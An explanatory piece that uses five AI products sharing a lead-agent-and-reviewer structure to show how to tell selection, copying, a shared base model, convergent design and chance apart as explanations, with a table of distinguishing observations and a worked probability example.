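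Suppose five AI products all organise their agents in the same way, with a lead agent that assigns the work and a separate reviewer that checks it. There are at least five possible explanations:

- **Selection:** products with this structure outlasted others and had more successors because the structure helped.
- **Copying:** makers of existing products took the structure from a rival.
- **Shared model:** all five products use the same base model, which tends to produce this structure or needs it to work well.
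- **Same problem:** designers at five companies worked out the same solution separately.
- **Chance:** products with other structures closed for unrelated reasons.

The table gives an observation that would help to separate each pair.

| Explanations | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Selection or copying | Release records. Selection replaces products that had other structures, while copying changes existing products. |
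| Selection or shared model | Survival among products on the same model. If selection is the cause, those with the structure should last longer or have more successors. |
| Selection or same problem | Dates of adoption. Designers can all adopt the structure before customers have had time to reward it. |
| Selection or chance | A randomised trial, plus the reason for each closure. Selection requires that the structure helped and that lacking it contributed to the closures. |
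| Copying or shared model | Products on other models. Makers can copy the structure into these products, but the shared model cannot explain it there. |
| Copying or same problem | Arbitrary details, such as an odd limit of 17 retries. Copies often keep them, and separate designers rarely invent the same ones. |
| Copying or chance | Earlier versions of the five products. If only chance closures were involved, all five had the structure from the start. |
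| Shared model or same problem | New design teams that use a different model. If they still choose the structure, the problem is the better explanation. |
| Shared model or chance | Many new attempts with the same model. If the model is the cause, most attempts should end with the structure. |
| Same problem or chance | Separate designers with the same brief. If the problem has one natural solution, most of them should find it. |

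Several explanations can be true together. One designer might solve the problem and the other four copy the solution, for example.

Suppose release records show ten products three years ago. Five already had the structure and kept it, which rules out recent copying among the survivors. The five without it have closed. If the closures were independent accidents, the chance that exactly those five would close is 1 in 252, which seems to be strong evidence for selection.

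But suppose the five closed products all depended on one model, the five survivors depended on another, and the first model's developer cut off access. All five closures then came from a single accident. If the other developer was equally likely to have cut off access instead, the chance of the same result was 1 in 2.

Even if a randomised trial then found that the structure improves results, the observer would still have to look at the closed products' customers to learn whether it spread for that reason. If customers were already leaving because of poor work, selection had begun before the cut-off and might have produced the same result without the cut-off. If they were satisfied and stayed until the last day, the structure spread by luck, even though it was better.
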